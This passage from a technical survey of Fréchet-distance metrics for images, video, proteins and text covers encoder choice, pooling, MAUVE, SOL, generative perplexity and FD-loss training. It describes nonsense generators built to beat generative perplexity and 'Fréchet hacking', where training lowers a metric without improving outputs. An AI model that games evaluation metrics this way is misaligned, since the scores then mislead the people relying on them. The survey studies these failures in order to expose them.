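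The same breakdown explains most of the rise in FID with more steps. Lee and Kim kept the directions from the 50-step comparison and computed each one's share of the distance at eight settings from 15 to 50 steps. The shares add up to the FID at every setting, so their changes add up to its change. The first direction accounted for 66% of the rise, and the next two for 3% and 2%. With more steps, the pictures became simpler on average and moved further from COCO's crowded photographs, while ImageReward improved. The shares of the top 440 or so directions together rose by 1.62 times the total change in FID, and the remaining shares fell by 0.62 times that change because the generated images varied slightly less along those directions.

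Two details make the result less striking. The first direction is nearly identical to the line between the two means (a cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). The gap between the means always lies along a single line, so one direction should account for a large share of the FID whenever that gap is large. The direction's name is also approximate, because the fitted combination of concepts has a cosine of 0.74 with it. The simplicity concept alone accounts for 10.9% of the FID and about two fifths of the rise, compared with 24% and two thirds for the direction named after it.

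Lee and Kim repeated the breakdown with DINOv2 features. The largest direction accounted for 14.0% of the distance and again matched simplicity of composition best, and the generated images were again shifted towards simple ones. The combination of concepts fitted less well (a cosine of 0.41), and they report this check only for the naming, not for the rise with more steps. The result still suggests that the shift is a property of the images and not of Inception.

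They also compared the six reference sets. More steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction every time, away from COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet and MJHQ-30K and towards the two sets of faces, which consist of simple pictures with one subject. This is a more concrete explanation than how tightly the features cluster. It also means that FID correctly indicates that the generated pictures become less like COCO's photographs, but that distance shouldn't be read as image quality.

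The method works for any Fréchet distance. For video, the usual version uses features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, and the distance barely changes when a clip flickers. Lee and Kim blurred real clips differently in every frame and found that 66% of the distance lay along ten directions linked to blur and only 27% along ten linked to flicker. With VideoMAE-v2, a network trained without labels and then tuned to recognise actions, the shares were 18% and 61%. For generated protein structures, 66% of the distance lay along one direction, which they interpreted as overly regular structure. Only 5.5% lay along the direction for a lack of beta sheets (a common folding pattern), which earlier work had partly blamed.

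### Comparing distances from different encoders

Fréchet distances from the networks that researchers use in place of Inception aren't on the same scale. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) measured how much the distances differ in pathology, where researchers usually use networks trained on microscope images of tissue. With each of six encoders, they computed the distance between two disjoint sets of 25,000 images from one collection. They call this distance, which should be small, the encoder's floor. They then computed the distance between that collection and a public one, TCGA, and divided it by the floor.

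| Encoder | Features | Floor | Distance to TCGA, divided by floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 1,024 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 8.5 | 16.3 |
| CONCH | 512 | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| UNI2-h | 1,536 | 35.9 | 7.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1,536 | 123.7 | 7.3 |
| Virchow2 | 1,280 | 175.2 | 7.6 |

For the same two halves, the floors differ by a factor of 30, and the number of features doesn't predict their order. A raw distance of 100 would be below the floor for Virchow2 and about 17 times the floor for Phikon-v2. Relative to its floor, Virchow2 is less than half as sensitive as Phikon-v2 to the difference from TCGA, even though its raw distance is much larger. Multiplying the last two columns gives raw distances of about 1,330 for Virchow2 and 98 for Phikon-v2.

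Dividing by the floor reduced the relative spread between encoders from 0.99 to 0.42 in the comparison with TCGA. Within the collection, the spread fell from 1.19 to 0.13, but that is nearly guaranteed because the distance and the floor come from the same kind of comparison. Subtracting the floor removed only 2% to 3% of the spread, because the result stays on each encoder's own scale.

Ratios are comparable only at the same sample size. The floor is mostly sample-size bias, which halves when the number of images doubles, while the true distance between two collections stays the same. Suppose the true distance is 100 and the bias is 10, so the ratio is 110/10 = 11. With twice as many images, it is 105/5 = 21.

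Calibration also doesn't make the encoders agree. Bhat and colleagues used six encoders to score two generators of tissue images, PixCell-256 and CytoSyn. CytoSyn was clearly better with CONCH, at 1.42 times the floor against 2.52 for PixCell-256. The two were close with Inception and Phikon-v2, and one encoder didn't favour CytoSyn. The comparison is uneven, because PixCell-256 received features of real images as input and CytoSyn generated freely. But all six encoders scored the same images, so a researcher using only one could have reported a clear winner or a near tie, depending on the encoder.

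## 2023 to 2026: which text encoder, and how its outputs are pooled

Researchers who score text must choose a network and a rule for pooling its outputs. InferSent took the maximum over a text's tokens, the Universal Sentence Encoder averaged them, the two versions of FBD used the [CLS] vector, and MAUVE used the last token. Nobody compared these rules systematically at the time. By 2026 several groups evaluating diffusion language models, a new kind of text generator, had found that both choices can change which model scores best.

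### What an average hides

Suppose a network outputs one number per token and every text has two tokens. All reference texts have the values (1, 3). Half of the generated texts also have (1, 3), and the other half have (0, 4).

Mean pooling maps every text in both sets to 2, so the Fréchet distance is 0 even though half of the generated texts are of a kind that never occurs in the reference set. Last-token pooling maps every reference text to 3, but maps half of the generated texts to 3 and half to 4, which gives the generated set mean 3.5 and variance 0.25. The squared difference in means and the squared difference in standard deviations are each 0.25, so the distance is 0.5.

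Mean pooling detects other differences better. If the unusual half had the values (5, 3), last-token pooling would give 3 for every text and a distance of 0, while mean pooling would give 2 or 4 for the generated texts and a distance of 2. In a real network the last token's vector also depends on the tokens before it, so an earlier difference rarely vanishes completely. *SOL* cites a 2026 proof that left-to-right language models almost surely give different texts different last-token vectors, but the proof doesn't establish how far apart the vectors are, and a tiny gap adds almost nothing to a Fréchet distance.

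### Text length under mean pooling

Mean pooling gives longer texts a narrower covariance, which probably explains part of FED's dependence on sentence length. The effect is weaker in real text than for independent tokens, because the tokens of a text share a topic and a style. If they have variance 1 and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average over $L$ tokens is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{L} + \rho,$$

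which never falls below $\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 0.28 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.22 for texts of 40, against 0.1 and 0.025 for independent tokens.

When token vectors are averaged, correlation between tokens makes a big difference to the Fréchet distance. Suppose two sets of texts differ only in length, with 10 tokens per text in one and 40 in the other, and the encoder has 768 uncorrelated features with unit variance. The distance between the sets is 19.2 if the tokens are independent and about 2.8 if every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.2. The second figure is still only a rough guide to real text, where neighbouring words are usually more closely related than distant ones.

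Averaging can also hide a difference in length. Suppose half of the reference texts have 10 tokens and half have 40, while all generated texts have 16. If the token vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension, the averaged vectors have variance $(0.1 + 0.025)/2 = 0.0625$ for the reference texts and $1/16 = 0.0625$ for the generated texts, so the Fréchet distance is 0.

### [CLS] vectors, unit length and whitening

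BERT reads a text in both directions, so its output at the special first token, [CLS], can draw on the whole text. This vector isn't an average over tokens, so its variance doesn't shrink automatically with length. Its contents depend on the network's training. RoBERTa's training omitted BERT's passage-matching task, so nothing in it required the [CLS] vector to summarise the text. RoBERTa's [CLS] vector still gave better results than BERT's in the 2021 dialogue study.

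The 2019 version of FBD used BERT's pooled output, which passes through an extra layer ending in tanh. This function maps every number to between −1 and 1. For example, 3 becomes 0.995 and 6 becomes 0.99999, so a difference between two large values has almost no effect on the distance.

Some researchers then divide every vector by its own length, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). The metric no longer depends on the encoder's units and can't exceed 4, because it is a squared distance and two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart. Normalising also removes part of the effect of text length. When token vectors are independent and average zero, the average of 40 is about half as long as the average of 10, and rescaling both to length 1 removes that difference.

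But normalising can also shrink a difference that matters. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 2 apart before normalising and about 0.2 apart after, because they share a large first coordinate. Their squared distance falls from 4 to about 0.04.

Whitening goes further and rescales the features so that the reference set has mean 0 and the identity matrix as its covariance. If the reference set has mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, every vector $x$ from either set becomes $\Sigma^{-1/2}(x - m)$. If the generated set then has mean $\mu$ and its covariance has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the Fréchet distance is

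$$\|\mu\|^2 + \sum_i \big(\sqrt{\lambda_i} - 1\big)^2.$$

Whitening scales each direction by how much the reference texts vary along it. If their variance is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and a generator's mean is off by 1 in both, each error contributes 1 to the distance without whitening. With whitening, the first contributes 0.01 and the second 100. The added weight on the low-variance direction is useful if that direction reflects something real texts almost never do, and harmful if it is mostly noise.

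Whitening also increases the sample-size bias relative to the variance of the features. The bias is fairly small for unwhitened features because most of their variance lies in a few directions, but whitening spreads the variance evenly across all directions. With 768 whitened features and 1,024 generated texts, a perfect generator would score more than 100. Keeping only the 128 directions in which the reference texts vary most lowers its score to about 4, or about 8 if the reference set also has only 1,024 texts and so adds its own sampling error.

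### Errors early in a text

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He et al., 2023) found that MAUVE on GPT-2's last-token vectors hardly changes when the beginning or middle of a text is damaged. *SOL* (October 2026) reproduced part of this finding by replacing tokens at the beginning with random ones, a change MAUVE did not detect.

The opposite problem is that MAUVE reacts strongly to how texts end. *SOL* showed this with diffusion language models, which start from a fully corrupted text and repair many positions at once. One of them, DUO, had a MAUVE of 0.836 when it sampled tokens at random in the last step, and 0.492 when it took the most likely token at each position instead. The second version's texts ended in a much narrower range of tokens than real texts do. Weighting these texts so that their last tokens occurred as often as in real text raised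 the score from 0.492 to 0.591. This closed 29% of the gap without changing the texts themselves.

Cutting the last eight tokens from every generated and reference text reduced the MAUVE gap between the medium and large versions of ELF, another diffusion model, from 0.168 to 0.024. The share of the large version's texts that ended with a full stop fell from 54.1% to 2.7%. Real texts compared with other real texts scored almost the same before and after the cut.

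These results are for MAUVE, but there is good reason to infer that the Fréchet distance on the same vectors has the same weakness. The closest test in *SOL* uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the vectors onto many random lines, matches the two sets in order on each line, and averages the results. It needs neither clusters nor a Gaussian fit. The test damaged ten tokens in each text of up to 256 tokens and compared GPT-2's last-token vectors with those of undamaged texts. Without any damage, the distance was 0.97.

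| Damage to ten tokens | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with random tokens | 2.55 | 3.75 | 23.92 |
| Shuffled | 3.50 | 2.65 | 23.56 |

So the weakness doesn't depend on MAUVE's clusters. The Fréchet distance should share it, because pairing each text with its own damaged copy is one valid way to pair the two sets, and so the Fréchet distance between them can't exceed the average squared distance the vectors move. If early damage barely moves the last-token vectors, the Fréchet distance must be small. It wouldn't be zero, though, since early damage still multiplied the sliced distance by about 2.6 to 3.6.

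Mean pooling removes most of this blind spot but causes other problems for MAUVE. The team inserted a meaningless marker at random places in 5,000 real texts, or shuffled some of their words, and computed MAUVE with both pooling rules.

| Share of words | Marker, last token | Marker, mean | Shuffled, last token | Shuffled, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| 5% | 0.789 | 0.471 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
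| 10% | 0.656 | 0.062 | 0.842 | 0.824 |
| 20% | 0.456 | 0.018 | 0.356 | 0.121 |
| 50% | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

With mean pooling, 10% of markers bring MAUVE close to its minimum, where it can't distinguish bad texts from worse ones. The markers probably shift all the averages in the same direction until the damaged and real texts share almost no clusters. On unnormalised vectors, the Fréchet distance keeps growing as the two sets move apart, so it should work better here.

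### Keeping every token

SOL, the score that gives the paper its name, avoids pooling. It treats each text as a cloud of all its token vectors and compares the two collections of clouds. It does this with random projections in four steps:

1. Project all token vectors onto a random line, so that each text becomes a list of numbers, and sort the list.
2. Multiply the sorted list by a random smooth curve and average the result, which leaves one number per text.
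3. Match the numbers of the two sets in order and compute the average squared gap.
4. Repeat this for many lines and curves, average the results, rescale by the number of features and take the square root.

The curve in step 2 can distinguish texts that have the same mean, such as (1, 3) and (0, 4) in the earlier example. If the curve is constant at 1, both texts give 2, as with mean pooling. If it is −1 for the lower half of the sorted list and +1 for the upper half, (1, 3) gives 1 and (0, 4) gives 2. Half of the generated texts now differ from the reference texts by 1, so the average squared gap is 0.5.

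On real text, averaging loses less than this example suggests. The team applied ten kinds of damage to texts of up to 128 tokens and compared SOL with a sliced distance on mean-pooled vectors, dividing each result by the distance between two undamaged sets. SOL rose more than the mean-pooled distance for nine of the ten. Shuffling selected words raised SOL to 15.75 times its undamaged value and the mean-pooled distance to 10.66 times. Duplicating and deleting passages raised the mean-pooled distance slightly more (8.83 times against 8.62).

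Using all tokens of a left-to-right network makes the metric more sensitive to early errors than to late ones, the reverse of the last-token problem, because an error affects the vectors of all tokens after it. The team shuffled a fifth of the tokens within either the first or the last 5% of each text. With the language model OLMo-2 as the encoder, SOL rose from 0.87 to 2.05 for the early errors but only to 0.91 for the late ones. With Dream, a diffusion language model that reads in both directions, it rose from 2.49 to 4.50 for the early errors and 4.62 for the late ones. Mean pooling over a left-to-right network probably has the same bias towards the beginning, since it averages the same vectors.

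SOL also changes less with the number of texts than MAUVE. The team computed MAUVE for one diffusion model with 500 to 25,000 texts and 50 to 2,500 clusters. With the usual rule of one cluster for every ten texts, the score fell as the number of texts grew and had not settled at 5,000. With a fixed number of clusters, the score between two sets of real sentences moved towards 1 as the sets grew. Two papers can therefore correctly report different MAUVE scores for the same model and data.

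Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, found the same tendency with smaller sets. Every generator they tested had a higher MAUVE with 128 texts than with 1,024. On web pages, the ranking changed noticeably between the two sample sizes (rank correlation 0.81), and one model dropped from fourth to eighth place. On short news sentences, the ranking barely changed.

### Generative perplexity and how to cheat it

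All these distances became more important because diffusion language models lack the usual score for language models, which is based on the probability a model assigns to a text. For a diffusion language model, this probability is a sum over all the ways the model could have generated the text, and their number grows exponentially with the text's length. Some models provide a bound on the probability, but the bound is tighter for some designs than for others, so a better bound doesn't always mean a better model.

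Researchers therefore adopted generative perplexity. They let the model generate texts and measure how improbable another language model, usually GPT-2 large, finds them. Lower is better. Let $G$ be the generator's distribution over texts of $L$ tokens and $R$ the distribution of the scoring model. Generative perplexity is then

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim G}\big[-\log R(X)\big]\Big) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{L}\big[H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R)\big]\Big),$$

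where $H(G)$ is the entropy of the generator's output, which measures how varied it is. Ordinary perplexity splits up in the same way, but its entropy term belongs to the real data and is the same for every model. Here it belongs to the generator, so a model can improve its score simply by producing less varied text.

Generative perplexity is lowest for a generator that always outputs the scoring model's single most probable text. Suppose there are only two possible texts, each one token long, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the scoring model. A generator that matches these probabilities exactly has a generative perplexity of 1.38, while one that always outputs the more likely text gets 1.11. The score also favours the scoring model itself. In *SOL*, with GPT-2 large as the scoring model, GPT-2 large scored 7.5 and the bigger GPT-2 XL scored 8.5.

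To catch repetitive text, researchers usually also report token entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are within each text. But it can't detect a generator that keeps producing the same varied text. *SOL* gradually replaced 3,000 real texts with copies of one of them. Token entropy stayed at about 5.44 throughout, and generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9.

Franca and Tong then built four generators that need no training and write nonsense:

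- Periodic-400 lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again from the top until it has 1,024 tokens. Its output is always the same.
- Mirror draws 512 tokens at random, according to their frequency among the 5,000 most common, and then repeats them.
- Phrase bank strings together random phrases of five tokens, taken from the 5,000 most common ones.
- Top-64 draws every token independently, according to its frequency among the 64 most common.

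They compared these with twelve trained models, eleven of them diffusion or related models and one an ordinary language model. Each generator produced 1,024 texts in the style of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The table shows seven of the trained models. The Fréchet distance uses features from GPT-2 large, although Franca and Tong call it FBD. The human ratings use the Elo scale from chess and come from 300 comparisons that nine people made between 35-word excerpts.

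| Generator | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | MAUVE | Fréchet distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | 0 | 1555 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 396.9 | 1594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 5.20 | 0.862 | 384.0 | 1628 |
| Ordinary language model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 | 372.2 | 1511 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 5.52 | 0.871 | 368.8 | 1495 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 5.62 | 0.780 | 371.8 | 1349 |
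| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 | 372.2 | 1406 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 716.3 | 1459 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 2227.6 | not rated |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 | 707.7 | not rated |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 | 623.6 | not rated |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 | 1106.4 | not rated |

Periodic-400 beats eleven of the twelve trained models on generative perplexity, and its token entropy is higher than that of real text. It is probably easy for GPT-2 to predict because everything after the 400th token is a repeat. Token entropy does distinguish Phrase bank and Top-64 from the trained models, which all have values between 5.18 and 5.64, but it doesn't distinguish Mirror from them.

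Subtracting the generator's entropy would in theory remove the reward for repetition. But 1,024 texts are too few to estimate that entropy, because nearly all of them are unique whether the generator could write millions of different texts or many billions. Franca and Tong instead tried subtracting the entropy of the tokens at each position across texts. With this correction, Periodic-400 lost its advantage, but Mirror scored better than every trained model, because the correction assumes that positions are independent and Mirror's second half copies its first.

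A generator that repeats the best-graded text gets the best possible result on any metric that grades texts one at a time and averages the grades. This includes perplexity, human ratings and ratings by other language models. Only a comparison between whole sets of texts can detect missing variety, which is why evaluations use MAUVE or a Fréchet distance here.

Even so, the Fréchet distance does poorly in this table. It gives Mirror and Phrase bank better scores than CoBit-M, a trained model that tends to repeat itself from text to text. Among the twelve trained models, its rank correlation with the human ratings is −0.24, against 0.39 for MAUVE and 0.66 for generative perplexity. Part of this is expected, because neither human ratings nor generative perplexity detects a lack of variety.

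The sample size is probably a bigger reason. GPT-2 large has 1,280 features, so with 1,024 texts the covariance is singular, and much of a score near 370 could be bias. Five of the trained models score within 0.7 of each other, too close to rank them. The distance of 0 for real text doesn't help us judge the bias, because it apparently comes from comparing the reference set with itself. Comparing the reference set with other real texts would give a more realistic minimum.

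### Five encoders and four distances

Franca and Tong also tested whether the encoder or the distance matters more by scoring 16 generators with every combination of five encoders and four distances. The encoders were GPT-2 large, BERT, RoBERTa, MPNet and E5, the last two of which were trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The distances were MAUVE, the Fréchet distance, the MMD with a bell-shaped kernel, and the energy distance, which compares the average distance between texts from different sets with the average distance within each set.

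Each encoder used its usual pooling rule and at most 512 tokens per text. The vectors were then scaled to length 1, whitened on the reference texts and reduced to 128 dimensions. This avoids the singular covariances used to compute the Fréchet scores in the table above.

With the encoder fixed, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically, with pairwise rank correlations between 0.922 and 0.997 and a mean of 0.970. Changing the encoder moved several trained models by many places, and ELF-M went from second to ninth. Stein and colleagues found the same pattern for images.

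The distances appear to agree slightly more than they do because four of the 16 generators write nonsense, and most distances separate those four from the trained models. If every distance put those four last in the same order but ordered the trained models at random, the rank correlation would still average about 0.58. Even if all the disagreement behind the actual average of 0.970 is among the twelve trained models, the rank correlation for those twelve is still about 0.93, so the distances do agree.

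The conclusion about encoders is less precise because the pooling rule changed together with the network, so either or both may have caused ELF-M's drop. Franca and Tong also normalised and whitened the vectors of every encoder, so the experiment doesn't show what these steps do. Normalising and whitening may have made the distances more alike, since they remove differences in scale that would otherwise contribute to the Fréchet distance.

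In 2018, Semeniuta and colleagues showed that three encoders all reacted to increasing damage in real text. The 2026 comparison instead tested which of several trained models is closest to real text, and the encoders disagreed. This contradicts how later papers cited the 2018 experiments, but not the experiments themselves, because an encoder can detect heavy damage and still rank two similar models in the wrong order.

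Encoders also differ in which kinds of damage to a text they detect. *SOL* reports that shuffling 1% of the words in 5,000 texts raised the squared SOL distance by 46% with GPT-2 large, but by only 2% to 6% with BGE, GTE and E5, three encoders designed for search and similar tasks. Such encoders learn to ignore small changes in wording, which helps with search but not with finding flaws in generated text. NeoBERT, a newer relative of BERT, did worse in one test, where its distance fell by about 6% when the share of inserted markers rose from 20% to 50%.

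*SOL* also compared encoders against human judgment, using the ratings of eight GPT-2 generators from Pillutla's study and new texts generated with the same settings. The table shows how well each score's ranking of the generators agrees with people's ratings of how human-like the texts were. Each number is a cautious estimate: the lowest rank correlation found when shifting each generator's score up or down by one standard deviation.

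| Score | GPT-2 large | OLMo-2 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| SOL | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.952 |

Here the choice of score matters as much as the choice of encoder. But SOL changes more than the distance, because it also replaces the single vector per text with all the token vectors. With eight generators, the smallest possible nonzero difference between two rank correlations is about 0.024, which is the gap between MAUVE and SOL on GPT-2 large. Dream's advantage with SOL is three times that, so the evidence for it is suggestive at best.

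### Synthetic court cases

People also use these distances to evaluate synthetic text, for example when it is meant to let them share data without exposing the people in it. The 2025 toolkit *SynthTextEval* demonstrates its scores on 1,268 European court cases. Its developers trained a language model on the cases twice, once normally and once with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single document. They then compared each model's output with the real training documents, and compared real test documents with the same training documents as a control.

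| Texts | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real test documents | 0.788 | 0.941 |
| Synthetic, normal training | 0.797 | 0.485 |
| Synthetic, differential privacy | 0.790 | 0.831 |

The synthetic cases score practically as well as real ones on the Fréchet distance, even though they are less than half as long on average. The three scores differ by at most 0.009, and sample-size bias could account for most of the 0.788 for real documents. The paper doesn't name the encoder used to compute the distance, so we can't tell whether its features are too coarse for legal text.

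MAUVE gives the private model's text a much better score than the normally trained model's, but this ranking may not suit every purpose. When the developers trained a classifier on each synthetic set to predict the country of a case, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.96 for the normally trained model's text and 0.54 for the private model's. A set of texts can match the overall distribution better and still lose details that a later task needs. *SynthTextEval* also describes MAUVE as robust to the choice of embedding, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 results for pooling and encoders.

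### Separate scores for fidelity and diversity

Semeniuta and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a single distance can't distinguish bad sentences from missing variety. Two proposals from 2026 measure sentence quality and variety separately.

Franca and Tong compare real and generated texts without an encoder. They fit one compression program to real texts and another to generated texts, then measure how many extra bits each needs for texts of the other kind. If the program fitted to generated texts compresses real ones badly, the generator leaves out part of what people write. If the program fitted to real texts compresses generated ones badly, the generator writes things that people don't. ELF-M scores 0.181 extra bits per byte on the first test and 0.050 on the second, so its texts look realistic but lack variety. Plaid is balanced, at 0.085 and 0.075. The programs use at most 2.5 bytes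 of context, so the comparison can reflect spelling and short word fragments but not whether a paragraph makes sense.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, keep the embeddings but replace the Gaussians. They summarise each set by a number of points with weights, which can be cluster centres that stand for topics or simply the individual texts. They then compute two costs:

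- The nearest-neighbour cost is the average distance from a generated point to the closest reference point.
- The full transport cost is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which uses plain instead of squared distances. It requires every reference point to receive its proper share of the generated texts.

Let $N$ be the nearest-neighbour cost, $W$ the full transport cost and $\kappa$ the average distance between two random points of the reference set. The scores are

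$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1, and their product is $e^{-W/\kappa}$. Dividing by $\kappa$ makes the scores independent of the encoder's units.

Suppose the reference texts are split evenly between two topics at positions 0 and 4 on a line, so $\kappa$ is 2. One generator places all its texts at 0. Its nearest-neighbour cost is 0, and its full cost is 2 because half of its texts would have to move to 4. Its fidelity is 1 and its diversity is about 0.37. A second generator covers both topics but places half of its texts at 1 and half at 5. Both of its costs are 1, so its fidelity is about 0.61 and its diversity is 1. The Fréchet distances are 8 for the first generator and 1 for the second, so the second is the better overall match, but these distances don't show whether a generator lacks fidelity or diversity.

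Wang and colleagues want to use the scores to choose training data for language models. They generated increasingly varied versions of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The diversity scores rose with the variety, while the fidelity scores stayed similar. Language models they trained on the more diverse versions also solved more of the real test problems.

They also tested the scores on Wikipedia articles and scientific papers with known topics, using embeddings from a small version of E5, and the scores changed as expected when topics were missing. In the *SOL* team's test, a larger E5 model was barely sensitive to a few shuffled words, so a high fidelity score with the small version may mean that the topics are right, but not that the sentences are well formed.

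## 2026: using the distance as a training objective

So far the distance has been used to evaluate finished generators. Every step of its calculation is differentiable, so a generator could in principle be trained to minimize it directly. Until 2026 most researchers considered this impractical, because a reliable score needs tens of thousands of images and a training step typically uses 64 to 1,024.

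### Why a single batch is too small

In each training step, a generator produces a batch of images, a formula called the loss scores them, and backpropagation computes how to change the generator's weights to lower the loss. Backpropagation has to keep intermediate results for every image in memory, so most groups can't use 50,000 images per step.

Computing the distance on one batch instead introduces the sample-size bias, which would also lead the generator to make images that are too alike. In the $N(0, I)$ example with 2,048 features and 1,000 samples, a generator gets the lowest average score when its features have only about two thirds of the correct standard deviation.

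Two groups tried it anyway in 2020. Doan, Manchanda and colleagues, in *Image Generation Via Minimizing Fréchet Distance in Discriminator Feature Space*, minimised the distance within each batch, using features from a GAN's own classifier. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj added FID, computed on 128 generated images per step, to the losses of three GANs. This lowered one GAN's ordinary FID on CIFAR-10 from 21.81 to 11.48, and they concluded that 128 images are enough for training. That may be true for weak generators, whose errors are large compared with the distortion. When Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tried it on a stronger generator in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84, even with batches of 1,024 images.

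### FD-loss

Yang and colleagues solved the problem by estimating the distance from a large population of images and learning from a small batch. Their method, FD-loss, improves a generator that has already finished its normal training:

1. Choose one or more frozen encoders. For each, compute the mean $m_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ of the real training images once.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the pretrained generator. Compute the mean $\mu$ of their feature vectors and the second moment $M$, which is the average of $xx^{\top}$.
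3. In each training step, generate 1,024 new images and mix their averages into the running ones.
4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the running statistics and the real ones.
5. Backpropagate through the 1,024 new images only, treating everything older as a constant, and update the generator.

The mixing in step 3 is a moving average:

$$\mu \leftarrow 0.999\,\mu + 0.001\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M \leftarrow 0.999\,M + 0.001\,M_{\text{batch}}, \qquad \Sigma = M - \mu\mu^{\top}.$$

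Let $T$ be the map that moves the Gaussian of the generated images onto the real one. The derivative of the distance shows that the loss pushes each new image with feature vector $x$ in the direction $T(x) - x$, towards its partner in the best pairing. A small batch is enough for step 5 because the large population determines $T$ and the batch only supplies the images to push. For example, if there is one feature, with mean 1 and variance 4 for generated images and mean 0 and variance 1 for real ones, then $T(x) = (x-1)/2$. The loss pushes an image with $x = 5$ towards 2 and leaves one with $x = -1$ alone.

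Yang and colleagues also tried storing the most recent feature vectors in a queue. A queue of 5,000 images lowered pMF-B's FID from 3.31 to 1.05, and one of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89. A queue of 500,000 did worse, at 1.22, which they attribute to old features that no longer describe the current generator. The moving average did best, at 0.81. It effectively averages over about two million images, many more than the longest queue, so the age of the features can't be the whole explanation.

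When the loss combines distances from several encoders, it divides each distance by its current value, treated as a constant, so that the encoder with the largest distances doesn't dominate.

### Scores inside and outside the trained space

Yang and colleagues tested FD-loss on three families of ImageNet generators. Two of them, pMF and iMF, already make an image in one pass through the network. The third, JiT, is a diffusion-type model that normally takes 50 steps, or 200 passes. It fails when limited to one pass, where its middle size, JiT-L, had an FID of 292. After FD-loss training on Inception features, JiT-L reached an FID of 0.77 in one pass, better than the original model's 2.59 with 50 steps.

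To make encoders comparable, FDr⁶ divides each distance by the distance between ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and its training set, measured with the same encoder. The validation photographs, which the generator never saw, therefore score 1. FDr⁶ averages this ratio over Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images and captions much as CLIP did.

The table shows pMF-B after training on different encoders. No version used CLIP.

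| Encoders in the loss | FID | DINOv2 ratio | MAE ratio | SigLIP ratio | CLIP ratio | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
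| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training on Inception features lowered FID by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID and halved the CLIP ratio. Yang and colleagues found that the version with the lowest FID didn't produce the best pictures, and that versions with much worse FIDs produced objects with better structure. They conclude that FID can rank generators wrongly and no longer measures quality well at this level.

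The evidence for that conclusion is partly their own inspection of samples. They also ran a human study, in which 17 people cast 2,929 votes between pairs of image grids, but all the trained generators in it used the combination of SigLIP, Inception and MAE, so it didn't compare the Inception version with the SigLIP version. The voters preferred these generators to the originals in all three families, but still preferred real photographs to the best of them.

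FID scores at this level also have little room left to improve. The largest generator of each family reached 0.72 after training on Inception alone, compared with 1.68 for the validation photographs. Most of that 0.72 is probably the plug-in bias that Chen and colleagues measured, about 0.63 at 50,000 images.

Yang and colleagues also used FD-loss to convert a text-to-image model, the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to single-pass generation, once with each of two reference sets. Three million web photographs gave the model a photographic style, and 60,000 pictures generated by GPT-4o made its images look like illustrations. They show only sample images for this experiment, but these illustrate that a generator learns the style of its reference set.

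### Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term Fréchet hacking for the main danger of this kind of training, in which the distance keeps falling in the feature space that the loss uses, while the images and the distances in other feature spaces stop improving or get worse.

In their simplest demonstration, they left the generator, pMF-B, unchanged and learned one fixed noise pattern to add to all its images, choosing the pattern only to lower FID. The noise was clearly visible, and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. They then trained the smallest JiT on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% and its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

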